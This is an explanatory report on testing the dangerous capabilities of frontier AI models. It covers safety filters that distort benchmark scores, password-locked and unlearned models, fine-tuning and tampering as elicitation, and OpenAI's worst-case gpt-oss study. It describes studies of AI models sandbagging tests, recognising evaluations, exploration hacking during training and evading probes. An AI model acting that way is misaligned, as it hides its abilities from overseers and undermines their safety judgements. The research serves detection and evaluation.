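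The extreme case is ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters covered the whole benchmark. *The Batch* shows a fallback rate of 100 per cent, and Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5. Mythos 5 passed between 84 and 93 per cent of the hidden checks, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed between 79 and 88 per cent. An outsider who ran ProgramBench on Fable 5 would have measured Opus 4.8 with fallback on and recorded a score of zero with it off.

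Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, took a more careful approach by comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without any fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of these, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. On all tasks, including some where Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's result, Fable 5 scored 22 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 24 per cent. Comparing models on the same unblocked tasks is fair to all of them, but the finding covers only the kinds of task that the filters let through.

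*The Batch* questions whether a test with the safeguards off would settle the matter, since the public cannot access that version. The objection is good if the claim is about the deployed service, but weaker if the concern is an attacker who gets past the filters or steals the weights.

### Why the blocked tasks are not a random sample

Filters block tasks by subject rather than at random, so the 70 per cent in the invented example is not a fair estimate for the whole test. The probe by seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. The filters blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the questions themselves were not the obstacle.

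A dangerous-capability test draws most of its tasks from the subjects that filters target. The tasks that get through tend to be those furthest from the danger, so the model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. The tester also cannot correct the score by assuming that the blocked tasks were the hardest. In the same probe, the filters blocked only 11 of 15 virology questions, fewer than in high-school biology, and none of the 15 on computer security. The samples are small, but they do not suggest that filters block harder questions more often.

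Whether a model refuses a task may depend more on the task's wording than on its content. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test of 16 combinations of model and surrounding software on 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published work, and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, and LatchBio takes this as a sign that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous ones had avoided obvious terms. Two tests of the same biology could therefore lose very different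 numbers of tasks to refusals because of their phrasing.

LatchBio also separated blocks at the API from refusals by the model. The API blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4 per cent. Those refusals came from the 60 per cent of tasks that reached the model, so it refused about one in 15 of the tasks it received. Its refusal rate without filters is unknown because the test doesn't show how it would have responded to the blocked tasks. LatchBio then asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. The API again blocked 40 per cent, but the model's refusals rose to 20 per cent. To measure how much ability each layer conceals, a tester needs to run the same tasks with the filters off, as SecureBio could with GPT-6.2 Astra.

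Some tests near the danger areas were not blocked. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws and found no safety refusals. Fixing flaws is defensive work, so this result does not contradict Vals AI's experience with its cybersecurity questions. The blocking rate on one test may not predict the rate on another in the same field, so testers have to measure it for each test.

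### When the service changes between tests

The June tests soon became impossible to repeat. On 12 June, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models under a US export control directive. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had added as a condition of reinstatement (Saxton, 2026, *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*).

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the July version of Fable 5 scored 54.8 per cent on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, roughly 10 points below its June result. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new filter, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Scores on Mercor's tests of professional services work hardly changed. On BridgeBench, a debugging test, the score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton, citing a report in the news outlet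 Decrypt, explains that only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5 and that the benchmark scored each rerouted task as zero. Some users had concluded that the model itself had become worse.

For the August update to its biology filters, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define a harmful request, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its own tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. A biological threshold test has to cover those fields, so the update did little for outside testers. It may also have made a low score easier to misread, since more of a biology test would now reach the model being tested while the most informative part stayed blocked.

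Later versions have kept the filters. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, released in November, very probably poses the same problem. Two weeks after that release, Anthropic's developer guide still described filter blocks for "Claude Fable models", although it named only versions 5 and 5.1. UK AISI's manual also attributed such filters to Claude 5 models in general. Neither document gives a blocking rate for 5.2, so it is unclear how much of a biology or cybersecurity test would reach the model.

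Anthropic announced the August update, but developers can also change a service without notice. SecureBio found such changes while developing BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that it describes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. PhD-level experts wrote the prompts, and SecureBio ran them on 52 models from 10 developers. A safe model should decline 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some are close to risky topics.

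In the three months SecureBio took to finish the study, refusals of the dangerous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 per cent. SecureBio traced the rise to new blocks at the API, and the model's answers to harmless prompts did not get worse. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. BioTIER measures whether a service refuses, not how good its answers are, so these shifts are not evidence of changes in ability. They show that the safeguards around a model can become stricter or looser while its name stays the same.

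Failed replications are hard to interpret because the developer may change the service between tests. If a second tester gets a lower score three months later, the first tester may have made a mistake, or the developer may have tightened a filter. A higher score may come from better elicitation or a looser filter. Neither tester can go back to the earlier service to find out, whereas anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight model can rerun the original test.

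If testers log the date, the route, every block and the model that produced each answer, later readers can at least recompute the range of possible scores. Testers can also rerun a fixed set of harmless questions alongside each test, with a second model as a control, as seconds0 did. A sudden rise in blocks on those questions would suggest that the filters had changed. But the questions might not reveal a hidden reduction in quality, because Anthropic's original safeguard targeted only requests about building AI.

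### Limits, terms and vetted users

Anthropic also counts blocked requests towards a tester's request limit, and it charges for biology requests even when its filter stops them before any output. Fallback to the weaker model fails if that model is overloaded or has reached its own limit. The API then returns the block instead, so a blended score can vary with how busy the service is.

Testers cannot read the model's full reasoning. Anthropic offers summaries of it, and one category of filter blocks requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. Without the full text, it is harder to tell whether a model misunderstood a task, lacked the knowledge or held back on purpose.

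A developer's terms of use can rule out a test. Anthropic requires all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because the questions lose their value if they leak.

Some developers relax their filters for vetted professionals. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to several models, including Mythos, with safeguards that permit more biology work. A tester who qualifies can learn more than the public can. But the programme refines the filters rather than removing them, so the tester still has to count blocked requests.

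## What fine-tuning and a view of the internals reveal

Turning off a closed model's live filters removes only one reason the model may fail a test it could pass. The others come from the model's training or how testers use it, and they remain even when a tester has the weights. Researchers study these reasons by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it without the key that unlocks it. Because they know the ability is there, they can tell which methods recover it.

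### Why a model may fail a test it could pass

Besides refusals and missing tools, the wording of a prompt can lower a model's score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester can spot most refusals by reading the answers, but an answer made worse by a bad prompt looks much like one from a weaker model.

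Sandbagging can be harder still to notice, because a model that underperforms deliberately may make plausible mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes several ways hidden underperformance could arise. A capable model might hold back as part of its own strategy, or a developer might train it to fool testers. It could also happen by accident, when training meant to delete dangerous knowledge only hides it.

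### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could sandbag only during tests, and its answers would then show only how it behaves when tested.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Reading the reasoning may not be enough to detect a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of being evaluated at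 a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning.

These figures measure behaviour rather than ability. A model can recognise a test and still perform at full ability, so evaluation awareness lowers a capability score only if the model also holds back. It is therefore mainly a problem for claims that a model falls below a capability threshold.

Testers have looked for signs of sandbagging in outputs alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts a method psychologists use to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options should get about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small models in the study were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of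 avoiding the correct answers, so they did not score that low. A model that imitates a weaker one would not score that low either.

Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a test in which models that nobody had trained to sandbag answered 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models never did.

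### Locked models and what a few examples can do

In 2024, researchers used password-locked models to measure how much hidden ability each method recovers. They fine-tuned models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

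Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took only a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. In a real test, Anthropic had measured Claude 3's abilities in weapons-related science and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and the researchers point out that weak demonstrations make such a test less conclusive.

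Without good demonstrations, a tester can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked less well in maths, where the locked models imitated a model so bad at maths that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

The study was a poor test of prompting because the researchers had made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting with worked examples alongside training against refusals, fine-tuning on correct answers, and steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. Some of their models had an ordinary password lock. Others had also undergone circuit breaking, further training that pushes the internal activity away from its usual pattern.

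Later papers agree on the outcome. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) says that only fine-tuning opened some of the locks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models. So in the hardest cases, a view of the internals could not replace further training.

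### Tampering as a test

Model tampering changes a model's weights or internal activity, while a prompt attack changes only its input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using models that had supposedly lost dangerous knowledge. They assembled 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight methods of "unlearning" hazardous biology, and tried five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each.

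The table shows how the original model and the best version from three of the eight methods scored on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Guessing earns about 25 per cent on this test.

| Version | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
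| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only prompt the model would have concluded that representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, had removed almost all of the knowledge, but tampering brought back nearly all of it. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering much better, but the models trained with it had lost so much general ability that they often struggled to write fluently.

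In two of the five prompt attacks, the wording was chosen using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes affect its output and are not available to customers of a closed model. Even so, the better of two forms of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI also contributed a private prompt attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. This estimate is useful for closed models too, since attackers may find better prompts than the testers did.

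Some of the fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, so the training might have taught the models the knowledge again instead of recovering it. But for six of the eight methods, even the shortest run raised the score by more than 25 points, which would be a lot to learn so quickly. Every version came from the same small model, which is a bigger limitation. Also, unlearning suppressed the knowledge, not a strategy for fooling testers, so the results do not show how well tampering works against sandbagging.

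### A blind test for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by hiding which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a separate blue team had to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were built from Llama-3.3-70B and imitated an 8-billion-parameter model. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises with tools. The other three did not sandbag, although the red team had given two of them odd behaviors to confuse the blue team. One of the three, Yew, was the 8-billion-parameter model, padded to look larger.

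The blue team had access to the models' weights throughout. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internals, then another 80 during which it was allowed to fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
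| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

At the halfway point the blue team had classified only Oak correctly, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident predictions, so the percentages are probably exaggerated. Prompting had misled the team, because new prompts improved Cedar's scores less than those of some honest models. The team suspected Yew because it expected more from a model of that apparent size.

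Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct example of the test task sharply raised its scores on many tests, which exposed its sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking tasks. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly concluded that Oak was probably not sandbagging. After the game, the researchers found that training on one example of a hacking task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so fine-tuning would have revealed the sandbagging but overstated its extent.

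Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. That may be enough for a threshold finding, because a tester can learn what a model can do without knowing why its first score was low.

Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved and most scores declined. A helpful-only version, such as the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received, solves refusals but may not reduce sandbagging.

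Examining the models' internals gave mixed results. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The probes did not work on Oak. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that random changes to the weights often improve a sandbagging model before they damage it. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best gain averaged about 9 per cent of the original score on tasks with sandbagging and 4 per cent on tasks without. The gains were too inconsistent to distinguish sandbagging from weak elicitation.

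*Introspection Adapters* (2026) got a somewhat better signal from Cedar and Oak. The adapters are small additions to a model that train it to describe behaviours it has learned. Both models described some form of sandbagging in 33 per cent of responses, against 15.8 per cent for comparable models that did not sandbag. Such a response is therefore about twice as likely from a sandbagger. An assessor who put the chance of sandbagging at 30 per cent would raise it to about 47 per cent after seeing one. However, the adapters failed to identify what the two models were doing.

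The results cover only ten models, across a practice game and the final, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. They do show that testers with access to the weights can work for weeks and still clear a model they should have flagged.

### Where fine-tuning fails

Oak's case suggests that fine-tuning has to cover the situation in which a model underperforms. Soopal and colleagues found the same with a much smaller model, which they had trained to fail maths problems whenever the prompt announced an external audit. They then fine-tuned it on 50 correct solutions whose prompts did not mention an audit. Its accuracy on audited problems fell from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

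The password-locked models were easier to unlock by fine-tuning because they underperformed unless they saw the password, so any ordinary example trained them in the locked state. The model in the audit experiment already solved ordinary problems correctly, so the extra examples did not push it to change its behaviour in an audit. A tester who does not know what triggers the underperformance can at least keep the training examples in exactly the same format as the test.

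Reinforcement learning can fail even in the right situation, because the model supplies the attempts from which it learns. In a common version, the model tries each task several times, and each attempt earns an advantage:

*advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward for the group) ÷ spread of rewards in the group*

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn more than their group's average reward. If every attempt in a group fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore can't reinforce an approach the model never tries. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per task, only about one group in 125 will contain a success.

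Jang and colleagues trained models to do exploration hacking, in which a model strategically changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result of the training. One model was a version of Qwen3-14B with a search tool, in a set-up that imitated OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss. It answered hazardous biology questions normally, but if a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation, it ran searches too vague to be useful. When the researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, it improved on untagged questions but got worse on tagged ones. A developer who saw only the tagged results would have taken them as evidence that the model was already near the limit of its ability.

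Reinforcement learning did overcome the resistance in models that Jang and colleagues had trained only briefly to underperform, and in most models that had merely been instructed to. Fine-tuning on correct examples, half of them with the evaluation tag, quickly restored full accuracy on the biology questions. It also worked on a coding model that had passed about 65 per cent of tests normally and 20 per cent when there were signs of a safety evaluation. The researchers took the examples for that model from a much smaller one and filtered out the poor solutions. Demonstrations from a weaker model can therefore be good enough if somebody can check them, which was not the case for the raw Llama 7B answers in the password-locked study.

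### What the internals add

Tan and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without retraining. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, then corrected the difference at a single layer as the model ran. The method worked in 28 of 33 cases, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and typically closed 96 per cent of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores. It failed at every layer on circuit-broken models, but the researchers restored the ability in those models by replaying the internal activity that the password produces.

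Both methods rely on an advantage that an outside tester may not have. Tan and colleagues needed examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging to calculate the correction, and they could produce these because they had built the lock. The tasks were also easy multiple-choice science questions.

Probes have a similar weakness. Soopal and colleagues trained one that perfectly distinguished their sandbagging model from the original. It then flagged 99 per cent of the examples from models they had fine-tuned harmlessly, so it had learned to detect fine-tuning. A probe trained against a harmless counterpart of the sandbagger worked for that pair but met their standard for only one of five new training runs. Adding more kinds of harmless model raised this to two.

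A tester who downloads an open-weight model can examine every part of it and still have no honest version to compare it with. The developer may have earlier checkpoints that would provide that comparison. The rules of UK AISI's game barred the blue team from working out which public models the red team had started from, which reflects how valuable it is to know the original model.

### The argument for deeper access

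In January 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders who see only inputs and outputs can miss dangerous abilities and struggle to check what a developer reports. They argued that deeper access would help with both, and that developers could limit the risk of leaks with technical, legal and physical safeguards, such as an interface that lets outsiders work on the internals without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, have since restated these points.

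Later experiments have strongly supported the argument for fine-tuning, which recovered abilities that prompts had missed in password-locked, unlearned and sandbagging models. Che and colleagues added evidence that fine-tuning can also indicate when a model is vulnerable to prompts that nobody has tried yet. Support for the value of reading the internals is weaker. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, and expected direct examination of the internals to reveal latent harmful abilities. The blue team could examine the internals, and its probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

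Apollo Research bases its case for white-box access mainly on evaluation awareness. It argues that testers should assume the problem is always present and that it distorts any black-box result. It makes three demands:

- Outside testers should get the model's unedited reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and a view of the internal activity.
- If a company can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it should let outsiders test the model in the same state.
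- Outsiders should have whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company shows that they do not need it or that something else works equally well.

As a tester, Apollo Research would benefit from these changes, but its demands can be judged on their merits. Of these, fine-tuning has the best experimental support, and some developers already sell it to customers through an interface. Charnock and colleagues class access to the model's reasoning and to a version without refusals as black-box access. A closed developer could therefore provide much of the list without revealing the model's internals.

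The case for access to internals is less settled. Apollo Research says that internal activity is harder to suppress through training than outputs are. That may be true, but Soopal and colleagues cite several studies in which models evaded monitors of internal activity, including one in which models learned to evade probes they had never encountered. Whether or not probes are reliable, if a company supports a safety claim with evidence from its model's internals, outsiders need the same access to check the claim.

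### From planted abilities to frontier models

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones, because the researchers usually trained the full ability into the model before adding the lock. In the password-locked study, tiny models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might also adapt to the tester's methods, which a simple lock cannot do.

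There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Cedar's red team trained it directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to work out when or how to hold back. A model without such training might have to reason about this in writing, where a tester could catch it. Taylor and colleagues saw a hint of this in their practice game, where one sandbagger, trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

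A more practical obstacle is that fine-tuning needs good examples. The experiments used benchmarks with known answers, but thresholds concern tasks such as producing a pathogen, for which testers may have no complete and correct demonstration and could not safely create one. They can train on related tasks, but this would not change a model that sandbags as selectively as Oak. If they can score the attempts, they can use reinforcement learning, but then they face the problem of exploration. For open-ended research, even scoring may be impossible. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations written by one model may disrupt another's distinctive reasoning style, so that fine-tuning lowers its score.

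The experiments also did not include sandbagging models of frontier size. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and most had between 3 and 14 billion. The evidence from frontier models is indirect. Jang and colleagues found that some frontier models reason explicitly about holding back during training if they learn enough about their situation, and that they do so more often when they discover the information themselves than when a prompt supplies it. The models were better at reasoning about the strategy than at acting on it. None of the experiments measured how often a frontier model sandbags of its own accord on a dangerous-capability test, or how often fine-tuning would fail to recover the hidden ability if it did.

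## The worst-case test of gpt-oss and what it cost

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with other models. The study, by Wallace and colleagues, is the fullest published account of testing an open model after modifying it as an attacker might.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

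Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models people could already use, and how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores once the weights were public. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

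That last assumption depends on data and expertise as well as money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $4.2 million. An attacker with $1 million could pay for about a quarter of it, but one with $5 million could pay for all of it and would be held back mainly by a lack of data and expertise.

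OpenAI first trained away the model's refusals and then trained it further in each field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on specialist questions and let it use a web browser. It added extra training on finding errors in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts there. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the modified weights private.

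### Biology: past the experts on some tests, behind on others

The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A tester who looked only at the released model would have missed that it could beat this baseline with extra training.

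The other tests in OpenAI's own set gave a less alarming picture. The table combines the paper's baselines with those in the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
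| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (stricter baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

Whether the model outperforms an expert on Tacit Knowledge depends on the choice of baseline. It fell short of expert performance on the two protocol tests, even after training aimed at that weakness.

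Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. The paper used a near-final checkpoint and the card used the release version, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and a one-point lead means little in any case.

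SecureBio supplied four further tests, covering work with dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and rare expert knowledge. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI, however, SecureBio's overall verdict placed gpt-oss below o3 in "reliability and depth". SecureBio also based that verdict on design tasks and manual probing, which may explain why it was less favourable than the test scores.

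Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. A tester with less money than OpenAI may therefore be able to get much of the gain without the most expensive specialist training.

### Cybersecurity: little to gain

The extra training barely changed the results in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed about 3 points below o3's. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed an attack on any of the networks without hints.

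The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also contributed little. The model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and what it found online helped in only 4 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to weak general skill at long tasks: the model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

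They also tried training on successful examples from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that with repeated attempts alone, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

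### How the scores became a finding of "not High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that, even after this training, gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Much of the support for this conclusion comes from the comparison with o3. If o3 is below the threshold and the worst-case version of gpt-oss is generally no more capable, gpt-oss should be below it too.

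But nobody outside OpenAI could check what the threshold was. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. That made ProtocolQA look decisive, so METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3 and below experts on certain tests, but not how close it came to a score that would have changed OpenAI's decision.

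### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI consulted METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, giving them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and an hour to question the paper's authors. The first results and transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had gone through similar training. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

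A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data that could be obtained. METR did not assess the model as a whole or the decision to release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR reports that, at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but changed none of its conclusions.

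OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. In its own table, METR lists eight of its recommendations as adopted, but it interprets the model card as indicating nine.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and retested every model. It added training data on debugging protocols and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. It also separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability, and stated its assumptions about the attacker.

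OpenAI declined to use more elaborate software around the model in every test because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, an imperfect test of real laboratory troubleshooting, because no other test measured quite the same skill. The reviewers improved the experiment, but METR never learned the threshold it was supposed to inform.

### Where the evidence is weak

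OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the rivals. OpenAI wanted to show that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, and the unequal treatment makes that conclusion more cautious, because equal treatment would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. However, the scores provide almost no evidence that the rivals were safe.

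OpenAI, the model's developer, did the training itself. It had better tools for this than almost any outsider, which is a good reason to take its failure to reach the High threshold seriously. But it also wanted to release the model, and it chose when to stop training and which tests to run. Because it kept the modified weights, reviewers could not train those versions further. Others can start from the released weights, but they would have to repeat the training before they could check the result.

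Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and the training data had gaps, such as the lack of previously unknown flaws in real software in the cybersecurity set. The effect of restoring the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out is also uncertain. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on roughly twice as much of the relevant data, so an attacker might gain little by restoring the filtered data. But comparing two different models is weak evidence, and Wallace and colleagues still list further training on the missing documents as a possible source of gains.

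### How the comparison has aged

The study's main reference point, o3, is now far behind the models that anyone can download. In December, Amazon (2026) published scores for its new open-weight model, Ergo, and a dozen other models. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent, Ergo 74.2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra 71.2. Closed models keep a large lead on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 per cent, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. Both open models still scored well above the 6.3 per cent of GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than o3.

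None of these tests measures skill in biological or cyber attacks, so they cannot show that Kimi or Ergo exceeds a threshold. They do make the 2025 result less reassuring about open models in general. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, and developers have since concentrated on improving that skill. Specialist training that added almost nothing to gpt-oss might add much more to a model that can already work towards a goal for hours.

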